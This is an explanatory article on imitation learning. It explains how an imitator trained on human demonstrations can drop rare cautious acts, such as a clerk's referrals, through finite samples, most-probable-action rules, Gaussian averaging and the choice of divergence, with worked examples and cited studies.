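# Rare cautious actions and rare cautious situations in human demonstrations

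## Imitation learning and two ways a cautious act can be rare

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of someone else acting. Engineers use it when showing a task is easier than writing down rules for it or a score to maximise. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, list self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robotics and video games among its uses. They also count text generation by language models, which learn to continue a passage as human writers did.

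The people in these records sometimes take *cautious actions*, meaning they decline, stop, slow down, check, or refer a decision to someone else. Most people seldom do these things, and a system can lose the caution while reproducing nearly everything else they do. How it loses the caution depends on why the caution was rare.

### Demonstrations, policies and visitation frequency

The *demonstrator* is the person whose behaviour is recorded, and the *imitator* is the system trained to copy it. A *demonstration* is a step-by-step record of what the demonstrator faced and did. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of an operator who steers an agent through a three-dimensional scene with a keyboard. At every step, the software stores the agent's position, its heading, the obstacles nearby and the operator's command (forward, left, stop).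 Each entry pairs a *situation* with an *action*. The situation, called the state in the technical literature, is all the information the imitator receives when it chooses an action. If the operator stopped because of a noise that no sensor picked up, the noise is not part of the situation.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action a in each situation s, usually written π(a|s). For any one situation, these probabilities add up to 1. A demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation has a deterministic policy, while a stochastic policy spreads the probability over several actions. Demonstrations don't show these probabilities directly. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, give the example of a car at a crossroads, where the record shows which turn the driver took but not any 80/20 split in the driver's policy. An imitator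 can learn such a split only from many passes through the same crossroads, or through crossroads that it treats as alike.

The *visitation frequency* d(s) is how often a policy leads to situation s. It depends on both the policy and the surroundings. A driver who drifts sees the edge of the road up close more often than one who keeps to the middle of the lane. An imitator that drives a little worse than its demonstrator therefore meets situations in different proportions from those in its training data (covariate shift). One mistake can also lead to situations in which further mistakes are more likely (compounding error).

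### Behaviour cloning and adversarial imitation

*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning of the demonstrator's action from the situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: collect demonstrations, choose the form of the model (such as a neural network), choose a loss that measures how far the model's actions are from the demonstrated ones, and adjust the model to minimize the loss over the data. When the actions form a fixed list of options, the standard loss for one record is −ln π(a|s), where π is the imitator's policy and a is the action the demonstrator took in situation s. A demonstrated action adds 0.69 to the loss if the imitator gave it probability 0.5, and 6.9 if the imitator gave it probability 0.001. Training uses only the stored records, so the imitator neither acts in the world nor asks the demonstrator further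 questions. Foster and colleagues describe behaviour cloning as the dominant way of learning from a fixed set of demonstrations.

*Adversarial imitation* trains the imitator's policy against a classifier, the *discriminator*, which estimates whether a situation-action pair came from the demonstrator or the imitator. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced the best-known method, GAIL, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The current policy acts in the environment to produce new pairs, and the discriminator trains on these and the demonstrator's pairs. The policy then learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, with high rewards for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. Training alternates between the two models, ideally until the discriminator can only guess. Because the imitator acts in a real or simulated environment throughout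 training, the comparison covers the situations the imitator brings about as well as its actions in them. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On a walking humanoid, it matched the demonstrator, while behaviour cloning never passed 60%. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations on a reaching task. These scores measure only how well the imitator did the task, so an imitator could score well and still omit a distinct kind of behaviour that the demonstrator showed occasionally, a failure called *mode dropping*.

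### The frequency of a pair is a product

Multiply how often a situation arises by how often the demonstrator takes a given action in it, and the result is the frequency of that situation-action pair:

frequency of (s, a) = d(s) × π(a|s)

Ho and Ermon write this product for tasks with many steps. There d(s) is the sum of the probabilities of being in s at each step t, starting from t = 0, with each probability multiplied by a discount γ^t that shrinks the later terms. They call the product the occupancy measure, which *Injective State-Image Mapping facilitates Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) describes as the "visitation frequency of state-action pairs". The definition in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also multiplies by (1 − γ), which makes the frequencies of all pairs add up to 1, so that each is a share of the total.

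The product d(s)π(a|s) can be small because either factor is small. A *rare cautious action* is one the demonstrator seldom takes in a common situation, so d(s) is large and π(a|s) is small. A *rare cautious situation* is one the demonstrator seldom meets but usually or always handles cautiously, so d(s) is small and π(a|s) is close to 1.

The frequency of the cautious pair alone does not reveal which of these a data set contains. The frequencies of all the pairs do. Ho and Ermon rely on an earlier theorem by Syed and colleagues that exactly one policy belongs to each occupancy measure, and the recipe for finding it is a division:

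π(a|s) = frequency of (s, a) ÷ sum of the frequencies of (s, a′) over every action a′

The sum in the denominator is d(s). The same one-to-one relation justifies comparing pair frequencies in GAIL. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) explains that if the imitator's frequencies match the demonstrator's everywhere, so does its policy. But for a situation with frequency zero, the division is zero by zero, which is undefined. Real data sets contain many zeros. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, a finite sample leaves most pairs with an observed frequency of exactly zero.

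### Two clerks

Two clerks approve payment requests, and each refers one request in 1,000 to a supervisor.

Clerk A refers one request in 1,000, and nothing on record distinguishes it from the requests the clerk approves. The amount, the payee and the documents all look the same. The clerk may be making spot checks or acting on hunches.

Clerk B refers every request with contradictory documents, such as an order and an invoice with different totals, and approves everything else. One request in 1,000 has contradictory documents.

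| | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation in which the clerk refers | Ordinary request | Request with contradictory documents |
| Share of requests of that kind, d(s) | 1 | 0.001 |
| Probability of referral in that situation, π(a\|s) | 0.001 | 1 |
| Overall referral rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |

No two real requests are identical, so a "situation" here means a group of requests that are alike in every respect that matters to the decision. All of Clerk A's requests form one such group. The clerk's decisions don't affect which requests arrive next, so d(s) is the share of requests that belong to situation s.

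The division above gives different results for the two clerks. For Clerk A's ordinary requests, referrals have frequency 0.001 and approvals have frequency 0.999, so the result is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999) = 0.001. For Clerk B's contradictory requests, referrals have frequency 0.001 and approvals have frequency 0, so the result is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0) = 1.

Suppose an office trains an imitator on 10,000 requests handled by each clerk. Each set will contain about ten referrals. Clerk A's ten are mixed in with about 9,990 approvals of requests that look the same, so the imitator has to learn a probability. Clerk B's ten are the only contradictory requests in the set, and all of them were referred, so the imitator has to learn what they have in common. With only 1,000 requests per clerk, the chance of seeing no referrals is about 37% for either clerk (0.999^1000). A sample without referrals still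 contains 1,000 examples of the relevant situation if it comes from Clerk A, but none if it comes from Clerk B. The probability of Clerk B's situation is then part of the *missing mass*, the total probability of situations that never occur in the demonstrations.

An adversarial method does not remove the ambiguity if one looks only at the referrals. According to *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, the best possible discriminator scores a pair by dividing the demonstrator's frequency for it by the sum of the demonstrator's and the imitator's. The demonstrator's frequency is 0.001 for both clerks' referrals, so the score does not depend on which clerk is being imitated. It is 0.5 if the imitator produces the pair at the same rate, and about 0.91 if the imitator produces it a tenth as often.

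The two habits are still poor substitutes for each other. An imitator of Clerk B that refers one request in 1,000 at random matches Clerk B's overall referral rate, but it approves 999 of every 1,000 requests with contradictory documents.

Many demonstrators fall between the clerks. One might refer a tenth of the requests from new suppliers, who send one request in 100, so the overall rate is again 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Another might make spot checks and also refer contradictory documents, so the overall rate is the sum of d(s) × π(a|s) over both kinds of request. Which case a clerk fits also depends on what the office records. If Clerk A's referrals in fact follow worried telephone calls, and the office begins to log the calls, Clerk A becomes a case like Clerk B without behaving any differently.

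Theorists have studied deterministic demonstrators, like Clerk B, more than stochastic ones. Foster and colleagues remark that behaviour cloning of stochastic demonstrators had received limited theoretical attention before their work, and Santana assumes a deterministic demonstrator in describing GAIL. Foster and colleagues consider tasks with a reward of at most 1 per step, a demonstrator whose policy is the same at every step, and a model able to represent that policy. They prove that the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs grows in proportion to the length of the task if the demonstrator is deterministic, but it can grow with the square of the length if the demonstrator is stochastic. These results concern the reward that an imitator forgoes. A referral that happens once in 1,000 requests may hardly affect the reward, so the results leave open whether the imitator goes on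 referring.

### What a check has to establish

An imitator that approves every request agrees with either clerk 99.9% of the time, so high overall agreement is weak evidence that an imitator has kept any of the clerk's caution. A convenient way to measure whether it has lost caution, and which kind, is the *retention ratio*, the imitator's rate of a behaviour divided by the demonstrator's. An imitator of Clerk A that refers one ordinary request in 5,000 has a retention ratio of 0.2. For Clerk B, the ratio should be calculated on contradictory requests alone, so an imitator that refers 600 of every 1,000 such requests has a ratio of 0.6, however it handles other requests.

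It also matters whether the imitator loses other equally rare behaviour as readily. Suppose that Clerk A pays one request in 1,000 before its due date, again with nothing on record to distinguish that request. If the imitator's retention ratio is 0.2 for both referrals and early payments, rarity is enough to explain the loss. If the ratio is 0.2 for referrals but 0.9 for early payments, the imitator shows *selective loss*, a greater loss of caution than of equally rare behaviour that is not cautious. For Clerk B, the comparison has to be with another habit tied to a rare kind of request. For example, if one invoice in 1,000 is in a foreign currency, the habit could be paying those invoices from a separate account.

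## Deciding which kind of rare caution a set of demonstrations contains

The example of the two clerks came with their habits already described. An analyst who receives a real set of records has to work out the demonstrator's habits from them, in this order:

1. Mark the cautious acts.
2. Fix what the imitator will receive as input.
3. Estimate the probability of caution given that input.
4. See whether caution spreads thinly over common inputs or concentrates near probability 1 in a few rare ones.

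Marking acts as cautious requires a rule, and people may disagree about it. Fingerprint examiners who compare a crime-scene print with a known person's print may report "inconclusive" instead of deciding whether the two match. According to *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Dror and Langenburg argued in 2019 that examiners should not have this option when there is enough information to decide, because it offers an "easy way out". An analyst who counts every inconclusive report as caution will have a different set of cautious acts to sort than one who excludes reports that were an easy way out.

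The analyst has to define the input s before estimating π(a|s), because the probability is undefined until then. If the imitator will see only the payment form, the clerk's diary does not belong in s, even if the analyst has a copy.

For the third step, the analyst either groups similar requests or fits a statistical model that predicts referral from the input. The analyst should then test the model on held-out requests, since a flexible model can score perfectly on the rest by memorising invoice numbers. Failure to predict is weaker evidence than success, because a better model or more referrals to learn from might still reveal a pattern.

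For the last step, a useful summary is the average of π(c|s) over the cautious acts, where c stands for caution:

average = Σ d(s) × π(c|s)² ÷ Σ d(s) × π(c|s)

Both sums run over all situations. The average is 0.001 for Clerk A, 1 for Clerk B, and 0.1 for the clerk who refers a tenth of the requests from new suppliers. An average near 0.5 is ambiguous because half the referrals may be near certainties and the other half spot checks, so the analyst should also look at the individual probabilities.

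The average is also the chance that a demonstrator who was cautious once will be cautious again on the same input, provided the two decisions are otherwise independent. An office can therefore check its estimate by slipping old referrals back into the clerk's queue. Clerk A would approve nearly all of them, while Clerk B would refer them all again.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) ran a retest of this kind in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. They gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each that the examiners had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them that the pairs were repeats. In a random sample of pairs from different fingers, examiners had originally reached no conclusion in 175 of 645 cases, and they reached none again in 73.1% of those 175. For pairs from the same finger, excluding those an examiner had wrongly judged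 to be from different fingers, they had originally reached no conclusion in 527 of 792 cases, and they reached none again in 90.9% of those 527. If every examiner had been equally likely to reach no conclusion on every pair within each group, the repeat rates would have been about 27% and 67%.

The changes of mind clustered on particular prints. Examiners had originally agreed unanimously on whether to declare a match for 257 of the 389 same-finger pairs, and someone reversed that decision on only 2 of those. Reversals occurred on 44 of the other 132. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the variation to borderline cases, in which an examiner must make a yes-or-no decision about evidence that varies by degrees. Caution was common in this study because the pairs were hard, so the repeat rates do not apply to a clerk who refers one request in 1,000. But an analyst should expect that a human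 demonstrator's probability of caution will not be close to 0 or 1 on some inputs.

### A phone call that nobody recorded

Suppose a clerk handles 100,000 requests and refers 100 of them. A worried phone call comes before 95 of the 100,000 requests, and the clerk refers 90 of those 95. The office doesn't log calls.

| | Requests | Referrals | Referral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a call | 95 | 90 | 94.7% |
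| No call | 99,905 | 10 | 0.01% |
| All requests, calls unrecorded | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

With a log of calls, most of the referrals belong to a rare cautious situation, and the cautious acts have an average probability of 0.85. Without the log, and if nothing else about a request indicates a call, the average is 0.001 and every referral looks like a rare cautious action.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove what an imitator learns when it lacks some of the demonstrator's information. They write f(s) for the part of the situation that the imitator sees. If training minimises the average of the loss −ln π(a|s), and the imitator can represent any policy based on what it sees, then its policy for an input o is the average of the demonstrator's policy over all the situations that look like o:

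π_imitator(o) = E[π_demonstrator(S) | f(S) = o]

Here the average is 0.00095 × 0.947 + 0.99905 × 0.0001, or 0.001. More records of the same kind will not change this, because 0.001 is the correct value for the quantity the model is trained to predict.

An imitator that learns this policy perfectly will refer about 100 of the next 100,000 requests, as the clerk did. If 95 of the 100,000 again follow a worried call, the imitator will refer about 0.1 of those 95 on average, whereas the clerk would have referred about 90. The chance that the imitator refers none of them is 91% (0.999^95). Its retention ratio is 1 over all requests but about 0.001 over those that follow a worried call, so the office loses nearly all the protection that the referrals gave it, even though its referral rate stays the same.

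According to *RAIL* (2026), an imitator can match the demonstrator exactly if, given the imitator's input, the demonstrator's action is independent of anything else the demonstrator observed. An analyst can test whether this condition holds for a suspected cause without establishing whether that cause was present for every request. In the example, the analyst would only need to ask the clerk or the telephone company which of the 100 referrals and 100 randomly chosen approvals followed a call. Ninety of the referrals would have, and probably none of the approvals.

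Some causes affect the record without passing through the demonstrator's judgement. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) separate unrecorded causes that the demonstrator sees from those that nobody sees. In their example, airline staff set profit margins based on unrecorded seasons and events, while fluctuating operating costs, unknown to the staff at the time, also affect the final ticket price. In the payments office, the equivalent would be a software fault that puts requests on hold. Once the analyst adds the fault to the input, the holds cluster around it, but they never reflected the clerk's caution and should no longer be marked as cautious.

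### What the demonstrator knows

Someone could log a phone call, but demonstrators also draw much of their knowledge from outside the records. A clerk with years in the job might recognise 999 of every 1,000 payees and refer the one who is unfamiliar. An imitator that recognises none of them should refer far more often than the clerk did.

Leo Gao argues in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that behaviour cloning trains the imitator to ask for help exactly as often as the human did, although it has less information. When it does not ask, it has to reproduce the actions of someone who had the missing information. The best it can do is equivalent to guessing that information from what it does have, then acting as confidently as if it had observed it. This is the averaging formula again, applied to a single decision, where the imitator draws one of the situations that fit the input and acts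 as the demonstrator would there. In the example, the imitator approves a stranger's request as confidently as someone who has dealt with the payee for years.

Gao thinks the worst feature of this failure is that nothing in the imitator's behaviour shows that information is missing. Gao also thinks it impractical to add everything the human knows to the input, because so much of it is implicit. An imitator can also know more than its demonstrator, in which case it will ask needless questions and then ignore the answers. This wastes effort but is usually less dangerous.

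The problem can remain even when the demonstrator and imitator have identical inputs. Gao gives the example of a calculator that costs a little to use. A person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses it, and an imitator that is bad at arithmetic learns to use it just as rarely. The condition in *RAIL* holds here and the imitator's retention ratio is 1, yet the imitator is less cautious than it should be because it has copied a level of caution suited to someone better at arithmetic.

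Gao offers an argument but no experiment. As evidence, Gao cites false statements of fact by GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models, but these may also have had other causes. Gao also describes an imitator that has reached the optimum of its training objective. Later training by reinforcement learning can move a system away from that optimum, as Gao says, because overconfidence reduces reward. The core of the argument does not depend on language models, though, since it follows from the result that Weihs and colleagues proved.

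Their own illustration is a game in which the demonstrator never makes the safe choice. In a version with four doors, one door opens with a fixed code and adds 1 point. Of the other three, one adds 2 points and the other two each subtract 2, and the winning door changes at random from game to game. The demonstrator knows which door wins and opens it every time. The imitator can't tell the three apart, so it learns to open one of them at random and loses an average of two-thirds of a point per game. It would have done better to learn the code, but the demonstrator never opened that door. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) similarly argues that a well-informed demonstrator never shows the exploration that a less informed imitator needs to gather information. The sorting procedure stops at its first step for such demonstrations because they contain no cautious acts to mark.

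### What happened earlier

A clerk who has just let a fraudulent payment through may refer the next few requests regardless of their content. If the input contains only the current request, those referrals look like spot checks.

There is good evidence that people's decisions depend on their earlier ones. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires all tended to decide the opposite way from their previous decision, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. The loan data are the cleanest, since they come from a field experiment in India that randomised the order of the files. In Chen and colleagues' 2014 draft, marked as preliminary, the effect reversed up to 9% of decisions among loan officers who approved about half their files and worked under a flat pay scheme. By their formula, a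 9% reversal rate at a 50% approval rate means that approval was 18 percentage points less likely after an approval than after a rejection. The effect was smaller under pay schemes that rewarded accuracy more strongly.

Doctors show a similar effect. In The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, a health economist describes her study of more than 86,000 deliveries at two hospitals. Complications during a vaginal delivery made the same doctor up to 3.6% more likely to perform a caesarean on the next patient. Rejecting a loan or performing a caesarean is not quite the same as making a referral, and most of these shifts are modest. These findings make it plausible that history explains some rare cautious acts, but they give no reason to expect that adding the history will make a one-in-1,000 referral nearly certain.

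The literature on risk suggests that the first piece of history to record is the reward collected so far. Muni, Derman and colleagues point out in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?* that standard methods assume a demonstrator who maximises average reward and decides from the current situation alone, whereas behavioural economists find that people are sensitive to risk and draw on past experience. In the model of *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a risk-sensitive demonstrator's policy depends on the past, but only through the reward collected so far. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) cites similar earlier results that, for several ways of penalising bad outcomes, a policy using the current situation and the running total of reward can generally achieve the optimum. For a clerk, the running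 total might be the month's losses. A clerk who refers large payments only when losses approach a limit looks erratic if the input leaves out the total, but much like Clerk B if the input includes it.

History can also substitute for causes that nobody recorded. If worried calls come in runs, a cluster of recent referrals suggests that another worried call is likely, and an imitator given those referrals can recover part of what the clerk knew. Shao and colleagues build their method on this idea. They also show that plain behaviour cloning from histories can go wrong when noise that the demonstrator never saw persists from one step to the next, because the imitator treats the noise as the demonstrator's intention. Their remedy assumes that the noise is added to the action and fades within a known number of steps. They note that the demonstrator's policy is generally impossible to identify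 without some such assumptions.

### Who made the decisions

Demonstrations often come from many people. Suppose 100 clerks handle 1,000 requests each. The pooled referral rate is 0.1% whether one clerk refers 10% of requests and the others refer none, or every clerk refers 0.1%. With the names removed, both cases produce the same kind of data, and an imitator learns to refer one request in 1,000.

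If the clerks' names are attached, counting referrals per clerk distinguishes the two offices. In one office, a single clerk made all of the roughly 100 referrals. In the other, about 37 clerks made none and most of the rest made one or two. A filter that removed unusual clerks before training would delete every referral in the first office and very few in the second. The names help with diagnosis, but they belong in the input only if the imitator will be told which clerk to act as. Even then, the careful clerk's referral rate is 10%, so referral is still a minority action in ordinary situations, though much less rare.

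Pooling can also make consistent people look random. In *Clinicians’ views of factors influencing decision-making for CS for first-time mothers*, a study of caesarean decisions, clinicians said their colleagues differed in how long they would tolerate signs of distress in the baby before intervening. Even if each clinician applied a firm threshold, the pooled records would show intervention in only some of the apparently identical cases. Ulery and colleagues could compare examiners' own inconsistency with the differences between examiners because they had retested the same people. On pairs of prints from different fingers, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as they disagreed with one another. Most of the disagreement in that study could therefore be explained without lasting differences between examiners.

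Differences between demonstrators also make it harder to tell whether earlier decisions affect later ones. Chen and colleagues start by regressing each decision on the one before it. In a pool of strict and lenient people, consecutive decisions will resemble each other even without such an effect, because both reflect the same person's general tendency. Subtracting each person's average makes consecutive decisions look negatively related when the record is short, because if one decision is above the average, the others must average below it. An analyst can estimate the size of these errors by shuffling the order of each person's decisions many times and repeating the test, since any association that remains after shuffling cannot come from the order of the decisions.

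### Caution as a matter of degree

A clerk either refers a request or does not, but slowing down and checking come in degrees. Suppose a clerk spends 2 minutes on most requests, 8 on those from new suppliers and 30 on those with contradictory documents. Requests from new suppliers are a cautious situation if caution means spending more than 5 minutes, but not if it means spending more than 20. Estimating the whole distribution of checking time for each kind of input is therefore safer than choosing a cut-off and estimating the probability of exceeding it.

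How much care a demonstrator takes is also evidence of what they fear. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, tested this with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer the rewards a demonstrator seems to be pursuing. They used a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge, a goal at the end of the cliff, and a very large penalty for falling off. At each move the player chose a direction and a level of carefulness c, and moved as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), so each extra level halved the chance of a slip. Each move also carried a penalty that rose linearly with c.

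The carefulness is informative because the player gives up points for it. In a simplified version where every slip does the same harm L and each level takes away 1 point, moving from level 4 to level 5 saves L/32 on average, and moving from 5 to 6 saves L/64. A player who stops at level 5 therefore shows that L is between 32 and 64. A record of the direction alone would show that the player avoids the cliff, but would give much less information about how bad the player thinks a fall would be.

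As a baseline, Hanslope and Aitchison gave 10,000 computer-generated runs to an existing method that does not account for carefulness. It located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. Their own method recovered the severity of the fall from 100 computer-generated runs with 14 levels of carefulness. They then turned the grid into a game in which the player held down a key for longer to move more carefully. One author played it 10 times, and a version of their method adapted to imperfect play again captured the severity, although the inferred rewards varied considerably from square to square.

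The contrast between 10 runs and 10,000 does not isolate the effect of carefulness, since the baseline also used a different algorithm and moves that never slipped. The player understood the game and its best strategy and had a key for stating how careful to be. Ordinary demonstrators don't state how careful they are being, and Hanslope and Aitchison suggest inferring it from signs such as the speed of an action. They fitted only rewards and did not test whether a system trained on the human runs would itself take more care near the cliff.

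## How training drops a cautious action that is rare in an ordinary situation

Clerk A refers one ordinary request in 1,000. Training can unintentionally produce an imitator that never refers any, and a small sample of demonstrations is enough to cause this.

### A rare action in a finite sample

Suppose an office trains an imitator by behaviour cloning on 1,000 of Clerk A's requests, of which the clerk referred k. If the imitator refers with probability q, its total loss is

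−k ln q − (1,000 − k) ln(1 − q)

The training loss is smallest when q = k/1,000, so the imitator learns the referral rate in its sample. About 37% of such samples contain no referral, another 37% contain one, 18% two, and 8% three or more. The learned rate therefore varies from 0% to 0.3% or higher, but its average over all samples is exactly 0.1%.

Log loss is therefore not biased against rare actions, since it can make referrals too common as well as remove them. But an office that trains only one imitator still has a 37% chance of getting one that never refers. A neural network does not usually give any action a probability of exactly zero, but if the data contain no referrals, every approval lowers the probability of referral a little further. With 10,000 requests, the chance of a sample without referrals falls to about 1 in 22,000, and the learned rate will usually be between 0.07% and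 0.13%.

The risk grows if the office later retrains on the imitator's own decisions, because after a round without referrals, later imitators have none to learn from. If each new imitator trains on 1,000 decisions by the previous one, referrals have disappeared by the second round in about 53% of cases and by the fifth in about 73%. The average referral rate across all cases is still 0.1%, because in a few cases the imitator ends up referring far too often.

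### Choosing the most probable action

An imitator that has learned Clerk A's policy perfectly can still stop referring requests once the office starts using it. Many systems take the most probable action instead of sampling from the learned probabilities. Approval has probability 0.999 for every ordinary request, so such a system approves them all, and the retention ratio falls from 1 to 0 without any change to the model. The system also drops the referrals of the clerk who refers a tenth of the requests from new suppliers. It keeps Clerk B's referrals, because referral is the most probable action for a request with contradictory documents.

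Language models often use milder versions of this rule. Sampling at a temperature T below 1 raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 0.7, Clerk A's referral rate drops from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000, a retention ratio of 0.05. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most probable options needed to reach a set total probability, such as 95%, and would remove the referral altogether.

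Engineers have a reason to make an imitator always take its most probable action, since this tends to raise its score. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) compared this rule with sampling actions on four simulated locomotion tasks. Taking the most probable action gave a higher average score in every comparison. On a one-legged hopping task with four demonstrations, an adversarial method called AIRL scored 3,393 with the most probable action and 2,561 with sampled ones. These were old experiments on tasks that reward steady movement, where a random departure from the best action rarely helps. An engineer who used such scores to decide how an imitator picks actions would remove its rare spot checks without noticing.

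### Averaging continuous actions

When actions are continuous, an imitator can lose a rare action even with unlimited data because of the shape of its policy. The policy is often a Gaussian, a bell curve centred on one value for each situation. Under log loss, the best centre is the average of the demonstrator's actions in that situation.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who steers left around an obstacle on some laps and right on others. A Gaussian imitator with a fixed spread learns to steer between the two, into the obstacle. *ABC* (Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in a small experiment. The experiment drew demonstrated actions from two clusters centred on −1 and 1 and rewarded actions near either centre, but behaviour cloning settled on −0.07.

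When two actions are equally common, their average is an action the demonstrator never takes, so the failure is easy to see. The loss of a rare action is harder to notice. Suppose a driver usually passes a certain junction at 50 km/h, but on one pass in 1,000 slows to 10 km/h to look around. The average is 49.96 km/h. If the imitator also learns the spread, the standard deviation is about 1.3 km/h, so 10 km/h is more than 30 standard deviations below the average. The imitator will practically never slow down, and its ordinary speed will differ from the driver's by too little for anyone to notice.

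An imitator that divides speeds into bands and learns a probability for each does not have this problem. Slowing down is then a rare action, like a referral, and whether the imitator still does it depends on the sample size and the execution rule.

### Three ways to score a mismatch

Adversarial methods compare the demonstrator's distribution of behaviour with the imitator's, so their treatment of rare actions depends on how they score a difference between the two. Write P for the demonstrator's frequency of each situation-action pair and Q for the imitator's. Three common scores, called divergences, are

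forward KL = Σ P ln(P/Q)

reverse KL = Σ Q ln(Q/P)

Jensen-Shannon = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler, and each sum runs over all pairs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. All three divergences are zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights each pair by how often the demonstrator produces it, so it is high when the imitator omits something. Reverse KL weights each pair by how often the imitator produces it, so it is high when the imitator adds something. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares P and Q with their average and is at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

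Ghasemipour and colleagues show that behaviour cloning minimises the forward KL between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the imitator's, averaged over the demonstrator's situations. The clerks' decisions do not affect which requests arrive next, so in their case this is the same as the forward KL between the frequencies of situation-action pairs.

If an imitator of Clerk A never refers, Q is 0 for referrals and 1 for approvals. The forward KL is infinite because it contains the term 0.001 × ln(0.001/0). The reverse KL is 1 × ln(1/0.999), or 0.0010 nats, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.00035 nats. The table compares this with other cases.

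| Imitator | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of Clerk A, refers 1 in 5,000 | 0.00081 | 0.00048 | 0.00015 |
| Of Clerk A, refers 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0059 | 0.00099 | 0.00034 |
| Of Clerk A, never refers | infinite | 0.0010 | 0.00035 |
| Of Clerk B, refers 600 of every 1,000 contradictory requests | 0.00051 | infinite | 0.00016 |
| Of Clerk B, approves everything | infinite | infinite | 0.00069 |

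Forward KL is a weak safeguard against losing Clerk A's referrals, because it is infinite only for an imitator whose probability of referring is exactly zero. An imitator that refers one request in a million has a forward KL of 0.0059 nats, although for the office it is no better than one that never refers.

If an imitator of Clerk B approves any contradictory requests, its reverse KL is infinite, because Clerk B never approves them. If Clerk B approved one in 100, an imitator that approved them all would have a reverse KL of 0.0046 nats, only a few times that of an imitator that drops Clerk A's referrals. The penalty also discourages approval only if the demonstrations include contradictory requests. If those requests all belong to the missing mass, reverse KL is infinite whether the imitator refers them or approves them, so it does not favor referring them.

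*Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Igl, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls an imitator realistic if the demonstrator could have done everything it does, and distributionally realistic if it also does these things as often as the demonstrator does. An imitator of Clerk A that never refers is realistic, since the clerk might have made every one of its approvals, but it is not distributionally realistic. An imitator of Clerk B that approves contradictory requests is not even realistic.

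Researchers call an objective *mode-seeking* if it favours realism over complete coverage, as reverse KL does, and *mode-covering* if it favours coverage, as forward KL does. Mode-seeking training therefore penalises the loss of Clerk A's caution only slightly but, if the demonstrations include contradictory requests, penalises the loss of Clerk B's heavily. The gap is much smaller under Jensen-Shannon divergence, which penalises Clerk B's imitator only twice as much as Clerk A's.

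### The disagreement over GAIL

GAIL minimises Jensen-Shannon divergence, and researchers disagree about whether that makes it mode-covering or mode-seeking. Ke and colleagues introduce the divergence as mode-covering. Ghasemipour and colleagues class GAIL and AIRL, which minimises reverse KL, as more mode-seeking than behaviour cloning. Wang, Merel and colleagues had already called GAIL "inherently mode-seeking" in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (2017).

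Neither label matters for an imitator that can match its demonstrator exactly, because all three divergences are then zero. To match Clerk A on ordinary requests, the imitator needs to represent only one probability, 0.001, which almost any model can do. A perfectly trained GAIL imitator would therefore refer one in 1,000 of these requests. If a GAIL imitator refers fewer, the cause must be a limited policy, the data, the optimisation or the discriminator.

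*Limited policies.* Ke and colleagues illustrate the effect of a limited policy with one situation and three actions. The demonstrator chooses a and b equally often and never chooses c. The imitator must always choose a, always choose b, or follow a mixed policy that chooses c some of the time and splits the rest between a and b. By the formula above, always choosing a has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.22. The mixed policy has the same divergence if it chooses c half the time. Minimising the divergence therefore selects a single action if the mixed policy would choose c more than half the time, and the mixed policy if it would choose c less often. Ke and colleagues say later in the paper that the divergence may behave either way, so neither "mode-covering" nor "mode-seeking" is a fixed property of GAIL.

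The outcome is less uncertain for Clerk A. Suppose the imitator must either approve every ordinary request or refer every one. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.00035 if it approves them and 0.69 if it refers them, so GAIL drops the referral. Reverse KL is also lower for approving, at 0.0010 against 6.9 for referring. Forward KL is infinite in both cases, so it cannot rank them.

GAIL compares the imitator with a finite sample of the demonstrator's behaviour. If that sample is one of the 37% that contain no referral, an imitator that matches it perfectly never refers.

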